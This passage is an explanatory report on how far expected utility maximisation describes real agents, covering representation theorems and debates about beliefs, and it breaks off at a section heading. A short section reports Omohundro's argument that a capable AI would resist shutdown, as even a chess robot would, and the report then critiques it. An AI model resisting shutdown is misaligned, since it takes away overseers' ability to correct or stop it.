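# How general is expected utility maximisation as a model of real agents?

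## What does it mean to say that an agent maximises expected utility?

Expected utility theory is a mathematical account of how an agent chooses among options when it cannot be sure what each will lead to. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. In the theory, the agent gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility, for how much it wants that outcome. For each option, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. It then chooses the option with the highest total, which is called the expected utility. Daniel Bernoulli reasoned about gambles in a similar way in 1738. The modern theory comes mainly from the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 and Leonard Savage in 1954.

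Philosophers mostly treat expected utility theory as a standard that a rational agent ought to meet, while classical economics often uses it to describe or predict what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes these two uses. The theory makes faulty predictions about many real-life choices, but this leaves open whether people should choose as it recommends. This report is about the descriptive use, since it asks how general the theory is as a model of real agents.

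### The formula and a worked example

Suppose someone going on a long walk has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Decision theorists break such a problem into acts, states and outcomes. The acts are the walker's options, which are to take the umbrella or leave it. The states are the circumstances outside the walker's control that affect the result, here rain or no rain. The outcomes are the things the walker has preferences about: being dry with free hands, being dry but carrying an umbrella, and being wet.

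Two sets of numbers complete the picture. Each state s has a probability P(s) between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. They can stand for the walker's own degrees of confidence or for objective chances; the mathematics works either way. A utility function U assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of an act a is then

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × U(outcome of a in s)

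where Σₛ means "add this up over all the states". Suppose that staying dry without an umbrella is worth 10 to the walker, carrying one 8, and getting wet 0, and that the chance of rain is 30%.

| | Rain (0.3) | No rain (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, hands free: 10 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Take the umbrella | dry, carrying it: 8 | dry, carrying it: 8 | 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 8 = 8 |

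An expected utility maximiser takes the umbrella, but a different forecast can change the choice. If p is the chance of rain, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 10 × (1 − p), while taking it has a utility of 8 whatever the weather. The two are equal at p = 0.2, so the walker leaves the umbrella at home if the chance of rain is below 20%.

In probability theory, an expectation is a probability-weighted average. The word "expected" is therefore a little misleading, as Wolfgang Schwarz points out in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 7, but someone who leaves it should expect to get either 10 or 0.

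The formula also assumes that the act doesn't affect which state obtains. Taking an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so the assumption holds there. It fails for a student who takes "will pass" and "won't pass" as the states, notices that skipping revision is more fun in both, and concludes that there is no point in studying. Studying changes the chance of passing, so the student has used the wrong states in the table.

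Outcomes must also be described carefully, so that they include everything the agent cares about. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives the example of choosing whether to live on a boat for a year. The outcome "life on a boat, no storm damage" is too coarse if the agent also cares how much money will be left. Thoma reports a test from the philosopher James Joyce, by which a description is still incomplete if the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some extra circumstance to the same outcome without it. The test is sensible, but it leaves a lot of freedom to whoever writes the descriptions.

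### Where the utility numbers come from

Decision theorists use lotteries to give meaning to numbers like the 8 for carrying an umbrella, which may otherwise look made up. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. For example, leaving the umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 30% is a lottery with a 70% chance of "dry, hands free" and a 30% chance of "wet". An agent prefers one lottery to another if it ranks the first higher, and is indifferent between them if it ranks them equally.

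We can set the scale at 0 for "wet" and 10 for "dry, hands free", then find the lottery between those two outcomes that the walker considers exactly as good as carrying the umbrella for certain. If that lottery gives an 80% chance of "dry, hands free", carrying the umbrella is at 8 on the scale. This value is another way of stating that the walker's choice changes at a 20% chance of rain.

Frank Ramsey proposed measuring utility through preferences over lotteries in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern later took up the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates it with holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

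The utilities carry more information than a ranking. If carrying the umbrella were worth 6 instead of 8, the order of the three outcomes would be the same, but on a 30% day the walker would leave the umbrella (7 against 6). Doubling every utility and adding 5, however, changes no choice. Leaving and taking the umbrella then score 19 and 21 instead of 7 and 8, so the walker still takes it. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so an outcome has no absolute utility and one person's 8 cannot be compared with another's. Two walkers with identical utilities might differ enormously in how much they suffer in the rain.

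Contemporary decision theorists typically use utility to encode preferences, so it need not measure pleasure, money or welfare. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill used the word for pleasure or happiness, which explains some of the confusion. A person who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners has a utility function that assigns the donation a higher value, which is consistent with the theory.

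Utility also differs from money. Bernoulli's example was a ticket costing 9,000 ducats that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average, yet Bernoulli thought that a rich man could sensibly buy it and a pauper could not, because each further ducat matters less to someone who already has many. The two men can make opposite choices about the ticket while both maximise expected utility.

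The word "preference" is also ambiguous. Many economists identify an agent's preferences with its choices, or its dispositions to choose, whereas most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. The economists' sense is easier to apply to a pigeon or a computer program, because it doesn't require deciding whether either one makes judgements.

### Choices that unfold over time

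Most real agents choose repeatedly and learn as they go. Suppose the walker goes out every day for a week. A history is the full sequence of observations and actions up to a given time. By Thursday, the walker's history includes every forecast, shower and umbrella decision so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible history. "Take the umbrella whenever the forecast is above 20%" is a policy, and so is "take it if it rained yesterday".

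The formula applies to policies as well as to single acts. Given the probabilities of the weather, each policy produces a lottery over whole weeks, and its expected utility is the sum of the utilities of those weeks, each multiplied by its probability. The important choice is whether to assign utilities to single days or to whole histories. If each day gets its own score and the scores are added, the walker cannot care about patterns across days, such as never carrying an umbrella two days running, whereas utilities assigned to whole histories allow the walker to care about any pattern.

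Computer scientists who build decision-making systems usually take the narrower option. With 100 possible states of the world at each of ten steps, there are 100¹⁰ possible sequences of states, far too many to score one by one. Schwarz explains that they therefore tend to assume that the value of a sequence is the sum of the values of its states, with later states counting for less. A designer then has to supply only 100 values and a discount factor. Expected utility theory does not require this assumption, and many conclusions depend on whether one makes it.

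### Three readings of the claim

"This agent maximises expected utility" can mean at least three things, and people often slide between them.

On the most literal reading, the agent stores probabilities and utilities, uses them to calculate the expected utility of each option, and acts on the result. One can build a program that does this for a small problem, but the calculation soon becomes unmanageable for larger ones. Schwarz imagines a robot with attitudes to only fifty logically independent propositions, far fewer than a realistic agent would have. Without simplifying assumptions, it would need to store more than a quadrillion probabilities and about as many utilities.

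On the weaker, as-if reading, the agent chooses as though it maximised expected utility, whatever happens inside it. Thoma's statement of the theory allows for this, since it requires agents to maximise expected utility "or act as if they did". Habits can meet this requirement. People who brush their teeth every morning without thinking may well be doing what a full calculation would show to be best, and they save the effort of calculating.

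Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as he can. He would find it taboo to put a price on a life, so he moves spending around until he can see no way to save more people. Setting aside complications with options too large for the budget, his decisions will look as though he had a price. Suppose he accepts everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects everything above $600,000, with nothing on offer in between. Then any price between those figures, such as $510,000 or $590,000, fits his behaviour, though he need not have one in mind.

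The third reading is that the agent *roughly* behaves as if it maximised expected utility. Usually, only this reading has a chance of being true of people. Schwarz offers £100 to anyone who can name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Winning only requires saying "181 and 457", and that answer follows logically from arithmetic that most people already accept. An ideal agent of the kind the theory describes would therefore collect the money, but hardly any real person would.

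But "roughly" needs a standard to measure against. Suppose carrying the umbrella really is worth 8 to a walker, who carries it only when the chance of rain is above 25%. This mistake loses at most half a unit of expected utility on any one walk. However, an observer who sees only the choices could equally describe the walker as a perfect maximiser for whom carrying the umbrella is worth 7.5. To call the walker an approximate maximiser, one needs either some evidence about the utilities besides these choices or a wider set of choices that no single utility function fits exactly.

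Philosophers also disagree about whether probabilities and utilities are psychologically real or just a convenient way to summarise an agent's preferences. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the psychological interpretation is preferable for describing agents, but that normative work cannot do without the summary interpretation. The descriptive part of this argument has some merit, because if real beliefs and desires produce an agent's choices, there is a reason to expect the same pattern in new situations, which a bare summary of past choices does not provide.

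### Being representable and being well described

How general the model is therefore depends on which behaviour can be represented as maximising expected utility, and on when that representation describes the agent well.

A set of choices is representable if there are some probabilities and utilities on which every choice in it has the highest expected utility available. Some sets are not representable. For example, suppose a walker strictly prefers to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 10%, leave it at 20% and take it again at 30%. No utilities for the three outcomes (carrying the umbrella, staying dry without it and getting wet) fit these preferences. As the chance of rain rises, the expected utility of leaving the umbrella changes linearly and that of taking it stays constant, so the two can cross only once, but the walker's preference switches twice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern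 gave general conditions, called axioms, that guarantee that preferences between lotteries have a representation of this kind.

However, this failure depends on there being only three outcomes. If "carrying an umbrella on a day with a 20% forecast" counts as a separate and especially unpleasant outcome, the walker becomes a maximiser again. In the extreme case, each outcome is an entire history. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* observes that any history of behaviour is then consistent with a utility function that ranks that history above all others. We therefore learn little about an agent from the fact that its behaviour can be represented in this way.

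Even a representation with sensible outcomes may misdescribe the agent. A walker who takes the umbrella might think rain 30% likely and rate carrying it at 8, or think rain only 10% likely, so that leaving it scores 9, and rate carrying it at 9.5. The choice fits both descriptions. More choices would rule out some combinations of beliefs and utilities, but would not on their own show which one the agent has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several philosophers' objection that an agent who can be represented as maximising expected utility, with beliefs that obey the laws of probability, can also be represented as failing to maximise it, with beliefs that break those laws. We need some further reason to prefer the first representation.

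The most useful reason is probably predictive. If the utilities inferred from last month's walks correctly forecast what the walker does this month, and do better than a simple rival such as "takes the umbrella when the sky is grey", the model has some predictive value even if it is not exact. Schwarz quotes the statistician George Box's remark that "all models are wrong", but a model that leaves out details can still capture a real pattern.

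### Why people who model AI systems care

People who want to anticipate how advanced AI systems will behave must often reason about systems that do not exist yet. A model of choice that held for any capable agent, whatever its design, would give them a starting point. Steve Omohundro made an influential case for using expected utility in this way in a 2008 talk, published as Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*. He argued that an agent which does not behave as if it maximised expected utility is open to exploitation, because it can lose resources without gaining anything it values, and that a system able to improve itself would want to remove such weaknesses. He concluded, among other things, that even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, because it could not win any more games once it was switched off.

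Yudkowsky similarly expects that if humans cannot catch a sufficiently advanced machine defeating its own purposes, it will by default look to them, "at least approximately", like an expected utility maximiser. Both men rely on the as-if reading, so showing that a system has no stored table of utilities does not refute either of them.

An agent can be represented as maximising expected utility even if that representation doesn't describe it well. Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown because he assumes that its utility depends on winning games. A robot whose utility function ranks whatever it does highest is also a maximiser, but we can't infer from this whether it would let anyone unplug it.

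Another objection is that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximiser. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's argument, raises this objection and notes that Omohundro accepts that real agents can be only approximately rational. One contributor to the online discussion *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers* suggests that researchers rely so heavily on expected utility maximisation because they have no good formal account of goal-directed systems that assumes less.

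## What do the representation theorems prove?

A representation theorem proves that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, the agent can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the simplest of the well-known ones, takes probabilities as given and concerns only preferences between lotteries. It therefore covers any agent whose preferences between lotteries obey its axioms, however the agent came by them.

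### The four axioms

The axioms below follow *VNM Theorem*, an entry on the online discussion site LessWrong. L ≻ M means that the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M, L ~ M that it is indifferent between them, and L ≽ M that it either prefers L or is indifferent. pL + (1 − p)M is a lottery that gives L with probability p and M otherwise. A lottery can therefore be a prize in another lottery, and the theorem treats such a compound lottery as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall chances.

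| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | L ≻ M, or M ≻ L, or L ~ M | The agent can compare any two lotteries. |
| Transitivity | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N | The comparisons form a consistent ranking. |
| Continuity | If L ≽ M ≽ N, then pL + (1 − p)N ~ M for some p from 0 to 1 | Some mixture of a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as one that lies between them. |
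| Independence | L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for any N and any p above 0 | Mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the agent prefers. |

Independence is the least obvious of the four. Suppose the walker will go out if a coin lands heads and stay at home and read if it lands tails. Independence implies that the walker's preference between taking and leaving the umbrella on heads doesn't depend on what happens on tails. That preference would be the same if the walker read a different book on tails, or did the accounts instead.

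### From the axioms to expected utility

One way to prove the theorem is to measure each outcome against the best and worst ones. In the umbrella example, the outcomes are B (dry with hands free, the best), C (dry but carrying the umbrella) and W (wet, the worst). Continuity guarantees that some gamble between B and W is exactly as good to the walker as C for certain. For this walker, that gamble has an 80% chance of B, so U(C) = 0.8 on a scale where U(B) = 1 and U(W) = 0.

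Now consider two more complicated lotteries, L and M:

| | Chance of B | Chance of C | Chance of W | Equivalent chance of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70 |
| M | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |

The last column comes from a substitution. The walker is indifferent between C and an 80% chance of B, so by independence we can replace C with that gamble in any lottery and the walker will be indifferent between the old lottery and the new one. In L, the 50% chance of C becomes a 40% chance of B and a 10% chance of W. Adding these to the chances already in L gives 70% for B and 30% for W. The same step turns M into a 72% chance of B and a 28% chance of W.

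Independence also implies that the walker prefers the 72% chance of B to the 70% chance. The two gambles share a 70% chance of B and a 28% chance of W. They differ only in the remaining 2%, where the first gives B and the second gives W, and the walker prefers B to W. By transitivity, M ≻ L.

The sums in the last column are expected utilities. Each outcome contributes its utility multiplied by its probability, so halving the chance of C halves its contribution. This linearity comes from the substitution step. Independence excludes preferences that conflict with that step, such as those of a walker who likes carrying the umbrella partly because it guarantees a dry walk. This walker could find C for certain as good as an 80% chance of B, but find a 50% chance of C, which guarantees nothing, worse than the substitution implies.

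With more outcomes, one repeats the measurement for each. The converse of the theorem also holds, since anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. The model can therefore represent preferences between lotteries if and only if they satisfy the axioms.

The theorem also proves that the utility function is unique up to scale and zero point. If U represents the agent's preferences through expected utility, the only other functions that do so have the form aU + b, where a is positive.

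However, this uniqueness holds only among representations that use the expected utility formula. An agent could instead calculate the expected utility of each lottery on the 0-to-1 scale, square the result, and pick the lottery with the highest square. It would score L at 0.49 and M at about 0.52, and its preferences would always match the walker's. The theorem proves that an expected utility description exists, but does not rule out other descriptions.

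If the axioms hold, the theorem lets us derive an agent's preferences between infinitely many lotteries from a few numbers. With three outcomes, we need only one. Once we know that U(C) is 0.8, we can work out the walker's preference between any two lotteries over B, C and W.

### Savage's route to probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities in lotteries as given, which is reasonable for casino games but less so for events like rain. Savage's theorem derives probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. According to Joyce (1999), in *Savage's Theory*, Savage wanted to justify expected utility maximisation by norms for preferences that someone could accept without already believing that they should maximise expected utility.

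Savage starts with a set of states and a set of outcomes. An act is any assignment of outcomes to states, and the agent has preferences between acts. We find out which of two events the agent considers more likely by asking it to choose which event to bet on for the same prize. An agent that would rather win £10 if it rains than win £10 if the train is late considers rain more likely.

Comparing an event with finer and finer divisions of the possibilities gives the agent's probability for it as a number. Suppose the agent regards all 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses as equally likely. If it would rather bet on rain than on a set of 307 of these sequences, but would rather bet on a set of 308 than on rain, then its probability for rain is between 0.2998 and 0.3008. More tosses would narrow the range.

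Savage's theorem assumes seven axioms. The agent must be able to rank all acts. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, changing that shared outcome must not affect the preference between them, which is Savage's counterpart of independence. Learning which event has occurred must not change how the agent ranks outcomes, unless the agent gave that event no weight. The size of the prize must not affect which event the agent would rather bet on, and the agent must prefer some outcome to another. The sixth axiom implies that the states can be divided as finely as the measurement requires. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that these six are enough to prove that a utility function exists for acts with finitely many possible outcomes. The seventh extends the result to acts with infinitely many.

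*Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) states that preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if they maximise expected utility for exactly one probability measure and a bounded utility function. A bounded function has a ceiling and a floor, so outcomes can't keep getting better or worse without limit. As before, the utilities are unique up to the choice of scale and zero point.

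Savage's theorem assumes a very large set of acts. For every outcome, the set must include a constant act that produces it in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Luce and Suppes objected to this, asking whether any act could produce total bliss for everyone even in states where a meteor has wiped out the human race. The set must also include an act for every way of mixing outcomes across events, including one that yields total bliss if a plague kills everybody and total misery if it doesn't.

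These demands are hard to reconcile with another of his assumptions, that an outcome is worth the same in every state. A bathing suit is worth more if one's friends are going to the beach than if they are going to the tennis courts, so "I have a bathing suit" is not a proper outcome, and "I bring a bathing suit to the beach" is a better one. But then there must be a constant act that results in my bringing a bathing suit to the beach in every state, even the one where everyone goes to play tennis. Describing the outcomes more carefully makes the constant acts stranger. Luce and Krantz found ways to weaken the assumptions, though Joyce argued that the set of acts remains implausibly rich.

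### Bolker, Jeffrey and preferences over propositions

Richard Jeffrey's theory, which uses a theorem Ethan Bolker proved in 1966, avoids these imaginary acts. The agent's preferences are between propositions, such as "it will rain today" or "I take my umbrella", and each proposition has both a probability and a utility. Jeffrey interprets the utility as news value, meaning how pleased or disappointed the agent would be to learn that the proposition is true. A proposition that is bound to be true is no news, and its value is 0. If a proposition can be true in several ways, its value is the probability-weighted average of their values.

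The agent's own acts are among the propositions, so the theory implies that an agent has degrees of belief about what it will do. Some philosophers object that a person who is still deciding should not assign probabilities to the options.

Jeffrey's approach also leaves the agent's beliefs less definite. Suppose someone considers sunshine 40% likely, with a news value of 3, and rain 60% likely, with a news value of −2. The average is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0, as it should be. Suppose instead that sunshine is 60% likely, with a value of 2, and rain 40% likely, with a value of −3. The average is again 0, and sunshine is still good news and rain bad news. The same change preserves the ranking of all more detailed propositions, provided that none of them has a value of −6 or lower on the original scale. The agent's preferences therefore fit both descriptions, which disagree about whether rain is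 more likely than sunshine.

In general, leaving aside the choice of unit, one can multiply the probability of each proposition by 1 + λU, where U is its utility, and divide its utility by the same factor, for any λ that keeps the factor positive for every proposition. In the example, λ is 1/6. An agent has a single probability function only if its utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because then the factor stays positive only when λ is 0.

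Steele and Stefánsson (2025), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, connect this freedom with Villegas's theorem that two probability functions on such an infinite domain are identical if they rank all propositions in the same order. So whenever the preferences allow more than one probability function, any two of those functions rank at least one pair of propositions differently. Joyce showed that adding a basic "more likely than" relation, with its own axioms, alongside the preferences can restore a unique probability function. But this relation adds information about beliefs that the preferences did not supply.

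| | Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Savage | Bolker and Jeffrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences are between | lotteries | acts | propositions |
| Probabilities | given in advance | derived from preferences | derived from preferences |
| Most demanding assumption | preferences over every mixture of lotteries | an act for every assignment of outcomes to states | propositions that can be divided without end, and probabilities for one's own acts |
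| How unique the result is | utility up to scale and zero point | one probability function; utility up to scale and zero point | probability and utility can change together |

### Ties between an act and a better one

Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, constructed an example of an agent that satisfies all of Savage's axioms but is willing to exchange an act for another that gives a strictly worse outcome in every state.

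This can happen because Savage's probabilities need only be finitely additive. The probabilities of finitely many mutually exclusive events add up in the usual way, but those of infinitely many need not. Suppose the states are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, ..., each with probability 0, although it is certain that one of them obtains. Act f has a utility of 0 in every state and act g has a utility of 1/n in state n, so g is better in every state.

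The first 999 states have a total probability of 0, so they don't affect the expected utility of g. In every other state g is worth at most 1/1,000, so its expected utility is at most 1/1,000. Leaving out the first 999,999 states instead shows that it is at most a millionth. We can repeat this with any finite number of states, so the expected utility of g is below every positive number and must be 0. The agent is therefore indifferent between f and g.

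*Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, an April 2026 post by Shuo Li on joint work with Jingni Yang, generalises such examples. If the states are countable, meaning they can be numbered as above, every preference relation that satisfies Savage's axioms contains a tie of this kind. For larger infinite sets of states, Li and Yang's proof also uses the axiom of constructibility, an assumption about sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute.

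The result also requires outcomes whose utilities are arbitrarily close together, so that the improvements can shrink towards zero. Every set of states must count as an event, and every assignment of outcomes to states as an act. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, lists what would block the construction: countable additivity (the requirement that probabilities add up even across an infinite sequence of non-overlapping events), an explicit axiom that the agent prefers improvements, or a restriction on the acts, outcomes or states.

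This hardly matters for modelling real agents, because no person or machine distinguishes infinitely many outcomes. Wakker notes that the agent always prefers the better act when the acts have finitely many outcomes, and that it never strictly prefers the worse one even in the infinite case. The finding does count against one defence of the model, that the axioms are attractive because they protect an agent from accepting something worse. It is less clear whether anyone could exploit the agent's indifference. Wakker concludes that a bettor could profit at the agent's expense, while Li's post treats this as depending on further assumptions about trade. To guarantee that the agent prefers what is better in every state, one has to add that requirement to Savage's axioms or limit what the axioms apply to.

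### What a record of choices can establish

All three theorems show that a representation exists if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, but they give no reason to believe that any particular agent's preferences do. This is hard to check because the axioms concern far more options than any agent ever faces.

The umbrella problem has two states and three outcomes, so it has nine acts in Savage's sense. The walker can choose only two of them. The other seven include an act that leaves the walker wet if it doesn't rain, and dry with free hands if it does. With ten states and the same three outcomes, there would be 59,049 acts, and Savage's axioms require infinitely many states.

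*A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) acknowledges that an agent can normally choose from only a small subset of the acts. It defends including the rest by arguing that Savage was describing an ideally rational agent, who could compare any two hypothetical decisions, and that adding options needn't change the agent's original preferences. This is a fair defence if the theory is a standard for rational choice, but if the theory is meant to describe real agents, the modeller may be inventing the preferences among the added options. A person asked to choose between two impossible acts might give a sensible answer, but it is much less clear that a pigeon has any preference between them.

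Even for options that an agent could face, a finite record of choices cannot show that the agent satisfies the axioms. Suppose we observe a walker at rain forecasts of 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 95%, and the walker takes the umbrella whenever the figure is above 20%. Every choice fits a utility of 0.8 for carrying it. But the same choices also fit a walker who would leave the umbrella at home at exactly 37%, and no utilities for the three outcomes would work for that walker. A record can conflict with the axioms, as it does when a preference switches twice. A long record without conflicts is inductive evidence that the agent's other choices will not conflict either, but the theorem adds nothing to that evidence.

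Continuity is particularly hard to test because it requires an exact probability at which the agent is indifferent. If the walker always leaves the umbrella when the chance of rain is 19% and always takes it at 21%, the point of indifference may lie between those probabilities, or there may be no such point. Finer forecasts would narrow this range but not eliminate it.

An agent that violates an axiom can still have measurable beliefs. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth 2023) proves a representation theorem from much weaker assumptions. We can use this theorem to define or measure the probabilities of an agent that is only partly rational and does not maximise expected utility.

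### From representation to belief and desire

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, argued that even if an agent satisfies Savage's axioms, we can't conclude that the probabilities and utilities in the theorem are the agent's beliefs and desires. The reason is that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

His construction can be applied to the walker, who thought rain 30% likely and had utilities of 10, 8 and 0. Multiplying each probability by 9 and adding 1 gives 3.7 for rain and 7.3 for no rain. These add up to 11, but something certain gets only 10, so they are not probabilities, even rescaled ones. The new rule for scoring an act multiplies each state's number by the utility of the outcome in that state, subtracts that utility once, and adds up the results. Leaving the umbrella scores 7.3 × 10 − 10 =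 63, and taking it scores (3.7 × 8 − 8) + (7.3 × 8 − 8) = 72. These scores are nine times the original expected utilities of 7 and 8. The same holds for every other act, so both descriptions always give the walker the same preferences.

Edward Elliott's draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* replies that Zynda's two descriptions differ only in notation. Lengths can also be written in two ways. Normally we add the lengths of two rods laid end to end, so 2 metres and 3 metres make 5. But we could record each length as a power of ten, writing 100 for 2 metres and 1,000 for 3 metres, and multiply to get 100,000, which stands for 5 metres. Physical laws would look different in the new notation, but the rods would be the same. Zynda's numbers are likewise the probabilities rewritten, and the rule for combining them undoes the rewriting.

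Elliott's reply seems right for this example, but he points out that it doesn't work for all of them. Suppose a second walker thinks rain is 50% likely and cares less about everything when it rains, so that every outcome has 0.6 times its usual utility if it rains and 1.4 times its usual utility if it doesn't. Leaving the umbrella is then worth 0.5 × 1.4 × 10 = 7, and taking it is worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 8 + 0.5 × 1.4 × 8 = 8. These totals match the first walker's, as do the totals for every other act. But this time the walkers differ psychologically, because the first expects a dry day and the second thinks rain is as likely as not.

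Savage's theorem assigns both walkers a 30% probability of rain because it assumes that each outcome is worth the same in every state. Its probability function is therefore unique only given that assumption. Offering the walkers bets on the weather wouldn't reveal the difference between them, because the second also cares less about money when it rains.

Attitudes to risk create a similar problem. A third walker might be 80% sure of a dry day, but treat an 80% chance as if it were 70% and a 20% chance as if it were 30%. This walker would also make the same choices about the umbrella.

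Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the probabilities and utilities a theorem derives from an agent's preferences need not match the agent's actual beliefs and desires. They observe that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but this doesn't make it one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain plan would do so, yet he prefers a plan that keeps her safe. Savage's theorem still assigns him his old probabilities and utilities, because his preferences are the same as before.

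One could object that such a Holmes is impossible, because beliefs and desires must produce preferences in a certain way. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this further claim needs its own support. If it is a claim about psychology, the evidence is against it, because people violate the axioms, and belief also interacts with fear, anger and habit. For example, someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room to avoid one. If it is a definition, so that "belief" means whatever the theorem assigns, it is true but may have little to do with what we ordinarily call belief, and agents who violate the axioms would have no beliefs in the new sense.

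Zynda suggested that only the features shared by all the rival representations are real. On the usual reading, this leaves just the order in which the agent ranks propositions by likelihood. Stefánsson (2016) likewise defends the view that comparative beliefs, such as thinking rain more likely than snow, are psychologically real but numerical degrees of belief are not. Meacham and Weisberg object that this view doesn't allow us to say that someone thinks one thing *much* more likely than another, although such differences seem to affect how long people deliberate and how they choose. Elliott agrees that there may be more to belief than order, and his comparison with length explains how a number can carry real information even though other systems of numbers would work equally well.

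None of this refutes the as-if reading, which makes no claim about what goes on inside the agent. But Meacham and Weisberg argue that defending only an "as if" norm doesn't require the theorem, because saying that an agent should act as if it maximised expected utility just means that its preferences should satisfy the axioms, which was the starting assumption. The same could be said about the descriptive claim. They have a point, but the theorem is more useful than this suggests for predicting behaviour. We can forecast whether a walker will take an umbrella tomorrow if we know that the walker values carrying one at 0.8, but not if we know only that the walker satisfies the four axioms.

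## What does the model forbid, and what is it wrongly thought to forbid?

The four axioms restrict how an agent's preferences between lotteries fit together, but they don't restrict what the agent cares about. An outcome can be a sum of money, but it can also be a whole history that includes the agent's own actions and promises. Many supposed counterexamples to the model therefore describe behaviour that an ordinary utility function can represent. Other behaviour conflicts with the model once we fix the list of outcomes.

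### Caution about money

An expected utility maximiser can refuse a bet that pays off on average, although people often assume it can't. The assumption holds if the agent's utility is proportional to money, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose the utility of £x is √x. Then £40 for certain has a utility of about 6.3, while an even chance of £0 or £100 has an expected utility of ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5. The agent takes the £40, even though the gamble pays £50 on average.

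*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a startup that has a 20% chance of paying back ten times the investment and otherwise loses all of it. Each pound invested returns £2 on average, but someone who stakes everything ten times in a row has only about one chance in ten million of avoiding bankruptcy. An investor can refuse to stake everything and still maximise expected utility, although the example looks like a reason to reject the model. For an investor with £100 and square-root utility, keeping the money gives a utility of 10, while staking all of it gives an expected utility of 0.2 × √1,000, or about 6.3. The best choice is to invest about £29, which gives an expected utility of about 10.5.

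Like Bernoulli, economists usually attribute risk aversion to the declining utility of extra money. The pseudonymous Academian, in *VNM expected utility theory* (2010), regards this built-in treatment of risk aversion as one of the theory's great strengths. Schwarz finds the treatment odd, since someone could value every pound equally and still dislike risk. Such an agent doesn't fit the model if the outcomes are sums of money.

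The declining utility of money also explains small bets badly, as *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours* points out, citing the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of winning £110 or losing £100, however rich they were. If declining utility explains this, an extra pound must lose at least one eleventh of its value to them each time their wealth rises by £210. The value of money then shrinks so fast that they would refuse any bet with an even chance of losing £2,000, however large the prize. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so something else must explain most refusals of small bets.

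### Goods that go together

The independence axiom does not require an agent to value each good separately from the others, though its name suggests that it does. One online introduction to the theory originally said that if you prefer an apple to an orange, you must still prefer the apple when the same small piece of apple is added to both. Its author corrected the passage after a reader objected.

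An expected utility maximiser can reverse its preference between two goods when the same extra is added to both. Suppose the utility of a apples and o oranges is √a + 0.9√o. An apple has utility 1 and an orange 0.9, so the agent prefers the apple. If we add a fifth of an apple to each option, the agent prefers the orange, because an orange and a fifth of an apple have utility of about 1.35, while 1.2 apples have only about 1.10. Some goods can also be useless alone. Someone who wants peanut butter only with jam might have a utility equal to the smaller of the two amounts.

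Independence concerns lotteries, in which the agent gets one prize or another. Suppose someone values peanut butter and jam only together, so having both jars is worth 1 and having either alone is worth 0. If a coin toss decides which jar they get, they never have both, so the gamble is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0. The axiom relies on the fact that an agent can't combine prizes from different branches of a lottery.

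### Rules, promises and limited goals

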